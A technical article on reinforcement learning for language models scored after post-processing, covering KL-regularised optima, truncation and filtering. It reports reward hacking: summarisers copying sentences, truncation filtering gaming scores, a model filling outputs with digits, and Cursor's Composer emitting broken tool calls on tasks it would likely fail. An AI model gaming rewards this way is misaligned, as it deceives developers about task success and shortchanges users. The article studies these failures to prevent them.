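# Optimising a model against a metric computed after post-processing of its output

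## Scoring a model on processed output: terms and basic mathematics

Developers who train a language model on mathematics problems commonly have it write out a whole solution, often hundreds of words long, and put the final answer in a box. A short program then compares the boxed answer with a stored one and ignores the rest. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes this setup in verl, a software library for such training, where the default prompt asks for a boxed answer and the score is based on it. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, used the same kind of check to train DeepSeek's reasoning models. During training, the average accuracy of one of them, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on a 2024 American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

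The score in such training depends on a few characters, but the training changes the model that produces the whole page. Many other systems also score text only after cutting it at a length limit, filtering it, splitting it into pieces, removing a section or picking one sample from several. The effect of training on the scored part is fairly obvious, but it is less obvious how training affects the rest and whether that effect matters.

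### Terms

The *raw output*, y, is everything the model generates, before any program changes it. The *processing step*, g, is the program that turns y into the *processed output*, g(y), by cutting, filtering, extracting, rewriting or selecting. The *metric*, m, is the rule that turns the processed output into a number. This number, m(g(y)), is the *reward* that the model is trained to increase. In the maths case, y is the full solution, g(y) is the string in the box, and m returns 1 if the string matches the stored answer and 0 if it does not. A *verifier* is a program or model that decides in this way whether an output earns the reward. It can accept a wrong output (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative).

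The *erased part* is whatever g removes, which in the maths case is all the working. Many raw outputs therefore share one processed output. For example, a clear derivation, a muddled one and a guess with no working all get the same reward if they end in a boxed 12.

The *intended aim* is what users or designers want from the model. The metric is a *proxy*, or measurable stand-in, for that aim.

### How training uses the score

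A language model is a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt, and in reinforcement learning it is called the *policy*, π. Training repeatedly samples outputs from the model, computes their rewards with the scoring program, and updates the model's parameters to make the higher-scoring outputs more likely.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method that Guo and colleagues used, samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and calculates each output's *advantage* by subtracting the group's average reward from the output's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. DeepSeek's groups had 16 outputs. If 4 of the 16 are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right output gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers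 that of the others. If all 16 outputs are right or all are wrong, the group provides no training signal because every reward equals the average.

Most descriptions of such training include a *KL penalty*, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. For a policy π and a reference model π_ref, usually the model before training, the divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over outputs y drawn from π. Training subtracts β times this quantity from the reward, so a larger β holds the policy closer to the reference. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) use the penalty to keep outputs varied and to keep the policy in the region where their learned score is still valid. In their style tasks, human raters judged only the style of a continuation, and the team relied on the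 penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. Protecting qualities that the score leaves out is the penalty's most important use when part of the output is erased before scoring.

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. In its current form, *Goodhart's law* is that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that when a language model is trained to raise a proxy, the true objective usually improves for a while and then gets worse. One experiment in the book split a set of human preference data in half and fitted a scoring model to each half. Training against one scoring model stopped improving scores on the other at around 150,000 training samples.

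*Reward hacking* means raising the reward without serving the intended aim. It does not require intent from the model. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2023) traces it to undesirable patterns that a learned scoring model wrongly rates highly. These errors can come from noise or accidental correlations in the scorer's training data, or from outputs unlike those it was trained on. Training a model on these scores can then amplify the patterns. The summarising models of Ziegler and colleagues may be an example. They learned to copy whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles, and human raters preferred the results to summaries written by people. The team suspected that some raters were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy.

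Those raters could see the copied sentences, so if anything was at fault, it was the metric. A processing step can cause the same kind of failure in another way. Even if the metric correctly scores everything it receives, the reward can rise while the output serves the intended aim less well, because the damage is in the part that processing removed.

### What users receive

Whether such damage matters depends on a fact that appears nowhere in the formula for the reward, namely what reaches the user. There are three situations:

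- Users receive g(y). A homework-checking service shows the boxed number and nothing else.
- Users receive y. A tutoring site shows the whole solution.
- Users receive y processed in some other way, h(y). An app shows the answer and the first ten lines of working.

Suppose that a training run with the box-reading reward makes answers more often right but the working sloppier. The run, the code and the rising reward curve are identical for all three products, but the effect on users differs. For the homework checker, this is an improvement. A program deletes the working before anyone receives it, so penalising the model for sloppiness would mean giving up right answers for no benefit. Students on the tutoring site lose a good part of what they came for. For the app, the effect depends on whether the sloppiness falls in the first ten lines, which the training score doesn't measure.

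In DeepSeek's design, the choice of g depends on the aim. Each general prompt belonged to either the helpfulness set or the safety set. For helpfulness prompts, g removed the reasoning, so Guo and colleagues scored only the final summary. They did this because the summary is the part that is useful to the user, and to interfere less with the underlying reasoning. For safety prompts, g changed nothing, and they scored harmlessness on the entire response, including the reasoning, because harmful content could appear anywhere in it.

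DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose reward covered the correctness of the answer and the placement of the tags around the reasoning, sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of reasoning. For its successor, DeepSeek-R1, the team added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the target language. This slightly reduced performance, but the team kept it because people found the text more readable. When people read text that g used to remove before scoring, the natural fix is to include some of that text in the score.

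Even when users receive only g(y), the metric can be a poor proxy for the quality of g(y). The erased text may also matter even though users never see it, because it takes computing time to generate and developers may want to read it to find out how the model reached its answer.

### The update reaches every token

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the log-probability of an output is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. For a reward on the whole output, the update follows the average over samples of

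m(g(y)) · ∇ log π(y) = m(g(y)) · Σ_t ∇ log π(y_t | earlier tokens),

where ∇ marks the direction in parameter space that raises the quantity after it fastest. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) sets out the left-hand form, with the entire response treated as a single action. The reward stands outside the sum. Take a right solution of 400 tokens with 3 of them inside the box. In the GRPO group above, all 400 tokens get the multiplier +1.73, including the 397 that the program discarded before it computed anything.

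Training favours a phrase that appears more often in right solutions than in wrong ones, whether or not the phrase helped make them right. A phrase that is equally common in both is pushed up in some samples and down in others, and on average the pushes cancel. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) observes that the gradient signal depends only on whether an output is correct, and not on how probability is spread among the correct outputs. The erased part of the output therefore changes at every training step, but the reward sets no target for it.

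### The optimum under a KL penalty

How far it moves has an exact answer in one idealised case. With a KL penalty, training tries to maximise

J(π) = average of m(g(y)) under π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

If π may be any distribution at all, the best one is

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(m(g(y))/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The result is well known. Ziegler and colleagues already computed with it in 2019, and *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) states it for the case at hand, a reasoning chain plus a solution with reward 1 if the answer is correct. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, has a proof of a few lines. Write out KL(π ‖ π_opt) using the formula for π_opt, rearrange, and the objective becomes

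J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt).

The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide, so J reaches its maximum only at π_opt.

Now take two raw outputs, y₁ and y₂, with the same processed output. They have the same reward, so the exponential factor and Z cancel from their ratio:

π_opt(y₁) / π_opt(y₂) = π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) whenever g(y₁) = g(y₂).

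Any two outputs with equal reward keep the same relative probability at the optimum as they had under the reference model. If the reference model wrote the clear solution ending in a boxed 12 three times as often as the muddled one, the optimal model does too. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) points out that lowering β therefore never helps a rare correct solution catch up with a common one.

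Splitting the penalty in two helps explain why. The KL divergence from the reference equals the divergence between the two distributions of *processed* outputs, plus the average divergence *within* each group of raw outputs that share a processed output. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses this kind of split for right and wrong answers. Only shifting probability between groups can raise the reward. Moving away from the reference within a group increases the KL penalty without changing the reward, so the optimum keeps the reference's distribution within each group. *Rate or Fate?* also considers a penalty on the between-group part alone and finds that it does not constrain the distribution within a group. By the same reasoning, a KL penalty computed only on processed outputs would leave the part that processing erases free to drift from the reference.

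At the exact optimum, the distribution of the erased part changes only because the probabilities of the groups change. Within each group, it stays the same as under the reference model. The change in frequency of any feature of the erased part equals the covariance, under the reference model, between having the feature and the factor exp(m(g(y))/β)/Z, so a feature uncorrelated with that factor keeps its old frequency.

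### The numbers worked through

Suppose the reference model is right 40% of the time. It shows clear working for 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, so 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 50% of all its answers have clear working. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is 0.5.

The optimum multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.39. This raises the odds from 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, to 4.93, a probability of about 83%. Clear working stays at 80% within right answers and 30% within wrong answers. Its overall frequency therefore rises by 22 points to 0.83 × 0.8 + 0.17 × 0.3, or about 72%, even though the metric does not measure it.

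In the reverse case, 30% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones have clear working, perhaps because the model writes carefully only on hard problems. The reward, the penalty and the gain in right answers are the same as before, but the share of all answers with clear working falls from 60% to about 38%. The table shows both cases for other values of β.

| β | Right answers | Clear working, if commoner among right answers | Clear working, if commoner among wrong answers |
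|---|---|---|---|
| reference model | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 52% | 56% | 54% |
| 1 | 64% | 62% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 72% | 38% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 79% | 31% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 80% | 30% |

In the favourable case, the rate of clear working never exceeds 80%, however small β becomes. The optimal policy only reweights what the reference would have written, so a feature can't become more common than it was among the reference's right answers. A policy that was right 83% of the time and always showed clear working would suit a tutoring site much better. At β = 0.5, however, it would score lower on the training objective, because it would earn the same reward with a KL penalty about 0.19 larger.

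The effect of a given β also depends on the reference model. Dymetman calculates that getting 90% of answers right requires a β of 0.23 if the reference is right 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it is right half the time. Two runs with the same β can therefore shift their erased parts by quite different amounts.

Published results show that unscored working can move in either direction. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* counts a solution as a success only if both the intermediate steps and the answer are right. It finds that training on answer correctness alone also improves the reasoning, starting early in the run. This roughly matches the favourable column of the table. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) measured how often Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, wrote program code when reasoning through logic puzzles.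 Although the reward did not concern code, rewarding correct answers made code rarer, while random rewards and rewards for format alone had no significant effect of that kind. The formula predicts no change under a random reward, because such a reward does not correlate with any feature of the output. It would also predict the fall under correct-answer rewards if the starting model was right less often when it wrote code. The paper itself speculates that training on correct answers steers the model towards reasoning in ordinary language.

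Other changes look too large for reweighting to explain. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew steadily during training, up to thousands of tokens. Reweighting could still account for some of this growth if the base model's rare correct answers to hard questions were its long ones. But it seems more likely that the trained model was writing things the base model almost never wrote.

### Where practice departs from the optimum

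**Shared parameters.** The derivation lets π be any distribution, but a real model's outputs all share a limited set of parameters, which may not be able to express π_opt. Dymetman gives a small example. Outputs are three tokens long, each token is 0, 1 or 2, and the verifier accepts an output if the first token equals the last. The reward does not depend on the middle token, so the middle token is an erased part. The formula implies that it should stay about as varied as in the reference for any given first and last tokens. But Dymetman trains a model that has access only to the second token when it picks the third. This model can match the ends only indirectly, by making the middle token a copy of the first. At β = 0.2, 97% of the probability is on 000, 111 and 222, and at β = 0.1, 97% is on 000 alone. The other six acceptable sequences have very little probability, though they would keep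 about 49% if one filtered the reference for acceptable outputs.

In this example, the erased part changed because the model needed it to produce the scored part. The working in a maths solution changes for the same reason. The example is exaggerated, since large language models can access all their earlier tokens. Dymetman presents the extension to these models as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem.

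**Finite training.** Ziegler and colleagues could compute the optimal reward for one of their tasks. After 2 million sampled continuations, the number used in their main experiments, the policy's reward was still well below the optimum, and more training closed most of the gap. For a part of the output that post-processing erases, noise during training may matter more than this shortfall. Updates to the probability of an irrelevant phrase cancel on average over many samples, but they may not cancel in a single group of 16. If a mannerism happens to appear in the few correct solutions, each of its tokens gets the full positive multiplier. Later rewards don't correct this accident, because none of them depends on the mannerism.

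**A weak or absent KL penalty.** Only the KL penalty opposes such drift, yet *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, 2025) reports that many implementations of GRPO drop it by setting β to 0. As Dymetman points out, every distribution over right answers then scores the same, whether it keeps all the reference's variety or always repeats a single solution. Which of them training reaches depends on the path it takes, and that path favours some right answers over others. If a policy has one adjustable number (a logit) per output, and a share p of its outputs is currently right, plain gradient ascent changes the log of the ratio π(y₁)/π(y₂) between two right outputs at the rate (1 − p) · (π(y₁) − π(y₂)). The more probable one pulls further ahead although both earn the same reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement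 Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure towards a few outcomes to the expected-reward objective itself, and describes the KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning.

A small β is not much better than none. Guo and colleagues used 0.001. At that value, a policy in the worked example that was always right but had abandoned clear working would be penalised by about 0.0016 of reward for the change. Guo and colleagues also replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps in a run of 10,400, so each new reference included any drift up to that point. Right answers are treated equally only if their rewards are exactly equal. GX-Chen and colleagues stress that small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. At β = 0.001, an advantage of 0.01 multiplies the odds by exp(10), about 22,000.

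A strong penalty can lower a model's success rate, and the effect varies a good deal with the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tried six values of β on a small model. At the largest, 0.3, the variety of solutions on the PantryPlan task was 0.93 on the paper's scale, compared with 0.91 before training, and the model's success rate with eight tries per problem was 82.5%. On MathIR, the same β brought that success rate down to 20.7%, while a rival method that rehearses solutions found earlier in training reached 81.6%.

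**Outputs that alter what g does.** The formula holds for whatever g computes. Which part of the output g discards can depend on the output itself. A second boxed answer or an unclosed bracket in the working can change which string the program extracts, and *Crossing the Reward Bridge* lists imperfect answer extraction among the things that disturb such rewards. The wording of a coding assistant's suggestion can determine whether a filter keeps it, and when g picks one sample out of several, whether a sample is kept depends on the others. Any token that changes what g returns can affect the reward, wherever it appears. If a stray bracket changes the reward from 0 to 1, then at β = 0.5 the optimum multiplies the odds of the version with the bracket, relative to the version without it, by 7.39, the same factor as for a right answer over a wrong one.

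## Text cut at a length limit

A program can enforce a length limit by deleting any raw output past the limit or by stopping the model when it reaches it. The effect on training depends on whether the missing part contained something users need, and on what reward the model gets when the cut leaves nothing that can be scored.

### Cutting at a full stop or a newline

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues had to set a reward for a model whose output was cut before it was judged. In their style tasks, the model continued a passage of fiction by 24 tokens, which rarely end where a sentence does. To make the raters' task more natural, the team drew samples until one had a full stop between tokens 16 and 24, cut the text there, and showed raters only what remained. For summaries of up to 75 tokens, they looked for a newline between tokens 55 and 75 and cut there. They called the full-stop test a crude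 approximation to the end of a sentence, and chose it because it was easy to build into training.

In training, a sample without the required mark got a fixed reward of −1. The team had scaled the scoring model so that the original model's outputs had a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This made −1 a clearly poor reward, though not the worst possible.

Without this rule, the model could have stopped producing full stops in the right place. The scoring model had learned from texts that ended at a full stop, so its scores for unfinished sentences would not have been based on human judgement. If those scores were high, training would have made unfinished sentences more common. Leaving such samples out of training, as some systems do with other kinds of invalid output, would have removed the pressure to produce a full stop. The raters would not have noticed either problem, because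 the team kept drawing samples until it found one with a full stop. If only one sample in ten had one, the team would have needed ten draws on average for each text the raters saw.

The text after the mark, at most 8 tokens of a story or 20 of a summary, was not scored. That was reasonable because the team wanted people to judge the shortened text.

The same experiments produced the summarisers that copied whole sentences. Raters preferred their output to human-written reference summaries 96% of the time on TL;DR, the Reddit dataset, and 84% of the time on news articles. Ziegler and colleagues attribute this to the raters rather than to the truncation. They had told raters to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but had not mentioned copying.

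Two other results in the paper support this explanation. On TL;DR, raters also preferred an untrained baseline that copies the first three sentences of the source to the human references 97% of the time. When the team started reinforcement learning from a model already trained on human summaries, the resulting model copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on TL;DR and 30% on news, although the newline rule still applied. Copying did help accuracy. On TL;DR, the team judged 26 of 30 summaries from the copying model accurate, compared with 11 of 30 from the model that copied less.

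### Token limits for reasoning models

Length limits now matter most in training models that write long chains of reasoning. The sampling program stops each response at a fixed number of tokens to save time and memory, so the model never writes the rest. Because the model normally gives its final answer last, a response that hits the limit usually has no answer to check, and the verifier returns 0.

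A response cut off at the length limit is sometimes still scored as correct. In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared training techniques on models from Alibaba's Qwen family. They found that some weaker models gave the right answer and then rambled on until they reached the limit. The verifier found the answer and returned 1, so the failure to stop did not lower the score.

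He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, set out what happens in the usual case. If every cut answer gets 0, then for each problem

average reward = (share of answers within the limit) × (accuracy of those answers).

Training can raise the average reward by bringing more answers under the limit or by making the uncut answers more accurate. One team trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, which cut about 40% of its answers at first. During the first 100 steps, the average reward rose mainly because fewer answers hit the limit. The accuracy of the uncut answers fell sharply over the same steps and then began to recover.

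For example, if 60% of answers finish and 70% of those are right, the average reward is 0.42. If 80% finish and 60% of those are right, it is 0.48. Accuracy among finished answers can fall without the reasoning getting worse, because hard problems tend to need longer answers and more of these now fit within the limit.

Whether the shorter answers are an improvement depends on the product's length limit. If the product also stops at 8K tokens, a cut answer is worthless to users and a reward of 0 is correct. If it allows 32K, users would have received the rest of the answer, so the 0 may be a false negative.

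### Three ways to treat a cut answer

Scoring a cut-off answer as wrong is the default. This matches what users get when the product has the same limit, and it discourages answers that repeat themselves without ending. In *PAEC* (2026), about a tenth of answers exceeded the 3,072-token limit at the start of training, and the share fell as the model adapted, which is the usual effect.

Some developers use the limit deliberately to reduce the compute used for reasoning. In *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), an answer receives a reward of 1 only if it is correct and no longer than a set threshold. *DLER* (2025) reports that this approach under GRPO shortened answers but reduced accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The paper attributes the decline to the variance that cutting adds to the rewards, which biases the advantages when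 they are normalised by each group's standard deviation. Using the standard deviation of the whole batch kept accuracy stable while answers still got shorter.

**Overlong filtering** treats the result of a cut-off answer as unknown and leaves that answer out of the update. *DAPO* (2025), a paper on a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that penalising an answer only for its length can penalise sound reasoning and make it harder for the model to learn which reasoning is valid.

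The effect of filtering depends on how the program computes the group's average and standard deviation. Suppose a GRPO group has 16 answers, of which 4 are right, 6 are wrong and 6 hit the limit. A program that filters out the 6 cut answers can still count them as zeros in both statistics, or it can compute both from the 10 finished answers alone. The two methods give the following advantages.

| Treatment | Each right answer | Each wrong answer | Each cut answer |
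|---|---|---|---|
| Score cut answers as wrong | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Filter, with statistics from all 16 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Filter, with statistics from the finished 10 | +1.22 | −0.82 | 0 |

When cut answers count as wrong, the advantages of the finished answers add up to +3.46 and those of the cut answers to −3.46, so the update pushes the model towards finishing. Filtering out the cut answers but computing the statistics from all 16 answers keeps the +3.46 and removes the push against cut answers. If the statistics come from the finished answers alone, both sums are zero and the update doesn't push the model towards finishing overall. A solution that is going badly then gets a higher advantage by running past the limit (0) than by finishing with a wrong answer (−0.82).

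**A graded length penalty** warns the model before it reaches the limit. In *DAPO*, the penalty is zero up to 16,384 tokens, then grows in a straight line to −1 at 20,480 tokens, where generation stops:

penalty = (16,384 − length) / 4,096 for lengths between 16,384 and 20,480.

Training adds this penalty to a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. A right answer of 18,432 tokens gets 0.5, and a wrong one of the same length gets −1.5. A right answer at the limit gets 0, which is still better than the −1 for a short wrong answer. The argument for this design is that the model learns about length from answers that finish, and correctness always counts for more than length.

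*Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) assigns 1 to a right answer, 0 to a wrong one and −1 to one that exceeds the length limit, so even a wrong guess scores higher than an answer that is too long.

*Anti-Length Shift* (2026) cuts answers only in groups where every answer is right, which would otherwise give no training signal. It shortens any answer that is unusually long for its group and scores the shortened text again. If the cut removes the result from 1 of 16 right answers, that answer's advantage becomes −3.87, while the others get +0.26 each. An answer that stated its result early and then rambled would keep its reward.

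### Five experiments on filtering

*DAPO* reports the clearest gain. Starting from Qwen2.5-32B, plain GRPO reached 30% on AIME 2024, and adding overlong filtering raised this to 36%. After another change to the algorithm, adding the graded penalty raised the score from 38% to 41%. The team added its changes one after another, so these gains may partly depend on the order.

He and colleagues tested both versions of filtering at 8K tokens on a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 by training it on R1's solutions. When the statistics came from the finished answers alone, accuracy among those answers rose, but the share of cut answers grew steadily and overall training accuracy fell. The filtered score improved while the model solved fewer problems within the limit, which the team called a form of reward hacking. Using statistics from the whole group gave a result between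 this one and no filtering, as expected from the sums above.

When the team then allowed 32K tokens on AIME 2024, all the versions had the same accuracy. So scoring cut answers as wrong had not visibly harmed longer reasoning, and it saved much computation. In the team's main maths run, training with an 8K limit shortened answers from an average of about 12,500 tokens to 5,400, with comparable accuracy at 32K. Later training with a higher limit made answers longer again and improved accuracy.

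Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, reached a different conclusion with a 7-billion-parameter model at Nvidia. They raised the length limit in stages and, at each stage, compared filtering out cut-off answers with penalising them. Filtering helped notably at 8K tokens, where about 30% of answers were initially too long, but less at 16K and hardly at all at 24K. At 32K, the model scored 70.2% on AIME 2024 when trained with filtering and 71.4% when trained without it.

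That last difference is small. The paper reports a standard deviation of 0.7 points for each AIME 2024 score, so the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 1 point. But the model trained with filtering also scored lower on AIME 2025 and on two versions of a programming benchmark, by up to 2.9 points. The model trained without filtering was still ahead on all four tests when the team allowed 64K tokens at test time, so its advantage did not come only from fitting more answers into 32K. However, both 32K runs started from a model that had already been through three stages of filtering, so the result may show only that a penalty is useful after filtering, not that it would have been better throughout.

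*Tricks or Traps?* found a similar pattern in Qwen3-8B and its base version. Filtering helped substantially with a limit of 8K tokens and much less with 20K. At 20K, many of the cut answers were repetitive or never-ending, while at 8K more of them contained extended reasoning that the limit had cut short.

At Microsoft, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025, *rStar2-Agent*) trained a 14-billion-parameter model that can run Python code while it reasons. With an 8K-token limit, its answers grew from about 1,000 tokens to about 4,000, and the share of cut answers settled at around 10%. Filtering out cut answers didn't help, and it increased the share of overlong ones. The team suspected that many of these contained repetition, which training no longer discouraged once the penalty for cut answers was gone. They kept the penalty, and the model adjusted within a few steps whenever the share of cut answers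 jumped. They present this as practical experience, not as proof that filtering can't work.

### Do the limit and the share of cut answers explain the conflict?

The table sets the results side by side, in order of the limit.

| Limit, and share cut where known | Experiment | Effect of filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 8K, about 40% at the start | He and colleagues | More cut answers, no gain at 32K |
| 8K, about 30% at the start | *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* | Notable gain |
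| 8K | *Tricks or Traps?* | Substantial gain |
| 8K, around 10% | Shang and colleagues | More overlong answers, no gain |
| 16K | *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* | Smaller gain |
| 16K, plus a 4K penalty zone | *DAPO* | AIME 2024 score up from 30% to 36% |
| 20K | *Tricks or Traps?* | Little gain |
| 24K | *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* | Almost none |
| 32K | *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* | Slight loss |

Within a single team's experiments, filtering helps less as the limit rises. But the limit can't explain the differences between teams, because filtering helped in only two of the four experiments at 8K.

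The share of cut answers explains the results slightly better. A penalty on 10% of answers causes fewer errors than one on 30%, so it makes sense that Shang and colleagues gained nothing from removing it. But then He and colleagues, who had the largest share of cut answers, should have gained the most. The starting models and the tests are unlikely to explain the difference, since both models descend from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and both teams tested on AIME 2024 with 32K tokens.

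Whether the cut answers would have been right probably matters more. Let s be the share of answers that hit the limit, and q the proportion of those that would have been right with a higher limit. Scoring all the cut answers as wrong mislabels s × q of all answers and correctly penalises s × (1 − q). If s is 30% and q is 60%, the penalty mislabels 18% of answers. If both are 10%, it mislabels only 1%, and filtering out the cut answers would mostly exempt wrong answers from the penalty.

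This fits the observations in *Tricks or Traps?*, where the cut answers at 8K included more real reasoning and filtering helped more. It also fits the repetition that Shang and colleagues suspected, and it might explain why the two 7-billion-parameter models gave different results. For its 8K stage, the AceReason team chose fairly simple problems, most of which DeepSeek-R1 could solve in 2,000 to 4,000 tokens, so many of the cut answers may have been heading toward a correct result. By contrast, He and colleagues had added hard problems to their data. This is a guess, but it could be tested directly by letting a sample of cut answers continue past the limit and counting how many turn out right.

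The result in *DAPO* is harder to interpret. *DAPO* justifies filtering as a way to protect sound reasoning, but also reports that excessively long samples often contain gibberish and repeated words. If most of its cut answers were like that, q was low and the six-point gain needs another explanation.

Two findings about filtering may both be right, although they seem to conflict. *Tricks or Traps?* reports that filtering reduced the proportion of cut answers that were repetitive, while Shang and colleagues report that filtering increased the proportion of all answers that were too long. If filtering lets sound answers grow past the limit, more answers will be cut, and a smaller fraction of them will be repetitive.

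Later work on coding models supports treating cut answers according to their content. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) varied the proportion of cut answers that training ignored. Ignoring more of them made answers lengthen faster and settle closer to the limit, and ignoring 30% made answers lengthen about as fast as ignoring all of them. When training ignored every cut answer, performance rose quickly and then dropped. The paper's preferred method ignores a cut answer only if it is not repetitive and has not already gone wrong. This method was more stable than ignoring all cut answers or none, and its final performance was higher.

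Filtering must also leave enough finished answers for the model to learn from. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which a large fraction of legitimately long answers hit the limit. Filtering discarded most of the batch and left too few answers in each group to differ from one another. The reward stopped improving, and the training loss did not show why. The remedy was to raise the limit so that good long answers could finish.

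### When every sample fills the limit

Learning can also stop this way without filtering. *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO*, a blog post about a small experiment, describes an attempt to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts in 20 characters. The reward was minus the distance between the summary's length and 20 characters, so a 20-character summary earned the maximum reward of 0 regardless of its content. The training library's default settings cut off each summary at 256 tokens.

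The model soon began to fill all 256 tokens with random numbers. A likely reason is that Qwen models use one token for each digit, while a token of English text often covers several characters. A model that writes ordinary English up to the limit produces perhaps 1,000 characters and gets a reward of about −980. If it writes digits instead, it produces 256 characters and gets −236. Switching to digits would therefore raise the reward even if the model never learned to stop.

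Within the first hundredth of a pass through the data, all 8 samples in each group had the same length and the same reward, so every advantage was zero. Only the KL penalty could still change the model. With β at 0.001, the divergence soon fell to about 0.05, but the reward stayed flat for the rest of the run. The post suggests, among other remedies, a larger KL penalty and a much lower token limit, which would make it easier for the model to reach 20 coherent characters.

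## Coding assistants scored only on outputs that were kept

In training for coding assistants, the processing step g may discard whole outputs rather than just the end of an answer, as a length limit usually does. It may drop every response with an invalid command, for example, or every suggestion the developer did not accept. g then returns either the full output or nothing. What the model learns depends on the reward assigned to an empty result, and whether that is a problem depends on whether giving the user nothing was reasonable.

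### Composer's broken tool calls

Composer is a coding model from Cursor, which makes a code editor. A developer describes a task, and the model works on it through *tool calls*, structured commands for reading files, editing them or running programs. A call is invalid if the software can't execute it, for instance because it names a tool that doesn't exist.

Cursor trains its Composer model partly on live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cursor deploys a version of the model, collects billions of tokens of interactions, converts users' reactions into rewards and updates the model's parameters. Cursor tests the updated model for regressions before releasing it. Each cycle takes about five hours. Training on live use is attractive because developers can simulate the computer a model works on much more easily than the person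 using it.

At first, the team training Composer discarded examples with invalid tool calls. Composer then learned to emit broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided the negative reward that a failed attempt could earn. The team fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples. This is the company's own account, and it includes no figures for how common broken calls became or how much they declined afterwards.

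Jackson and colleagues also argue that reward hacking is more likely to come to light in live training than in simulation, since real users trying to get work done are less forgiving than a benchmark. The broken calls fit that argument poorly. Users' reactions can correct a model only if g keeps the examples they react to, and although users presumably noticed the broken calls, the training program deleted those examples before it computed any reward.

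### Why broken calls spread without a reward

Ordinary gradient updates are enough to produce the broken calls that the Cursor post describes as deliberate, even if none of them receives a positive reward.

Suppose the model attempts a task with probability q and emits a broken call with probability 1 − q. An attempt succeeds with probability p and earns +1 for success or −1 for failure, so its average reward is 2p − 1. The logit z, a single adjustable number, sets q = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). A small increase in z raises log q at the rate 1 − q and lowers log(1 − q) at the rate q. The expected gradient for z is the average, over the model's actions, of the reward times the signed rate at which the log-probability of the chosen action changes with z.

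If training drops broken calls, only attempts contribute:

push = q · (2p − 1) · (1 − q) = q(1 − q)(2p − 1).

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives the same kind of factor, a probability times one minus that probability, for choosing a token from a whole vocabulary. The push is negative whenever p, the chance of success, is below one half. On a task with a 20% chance of success, it is about −0.03 when the model attempts the task 95% of the time and −0.15 when it attempts the task half the time, so the drift speeds up once it has begun. The probability that attempts lose goes to the broken call, which is the only other option here.

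Now score a broken call as −1. This adds a second term, (1 − q) · (−1) · (−q) = q(1 − q), and the total becomes

push = q(1 − q)(2p − 1) + q(1 − q) = q(1 − q) · 2p.

This is never negative, and it is zero only when p is zero, because then an attempt and a broken call are equally bad. For the 20% task at q = 0.5 it is +0.1. More generally, if a broken call earns r, training makes attempts more likely when p is above (1 + r)/2. With r = −0.5, the model would still learn to break its calls on tasks with less than a 25% chance of success.

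Many training methods subtract a baseline b, such as the average reward over all tasks, from every reward. If broken calls are dropped, the push becomes q(1 − q)(2p − 1 − b), and training makes attempts less likely whenever p is below (1 + b)/2. If the average reward is 0.5, this happens on every task with less than a 75% chance of success. As a model improves on easy tasks, b rises, so the model would start breaking its calls on moderately hard ones. When broken calls count as −1, the baseline cancels and the push is again q(1 − q) · 2p.

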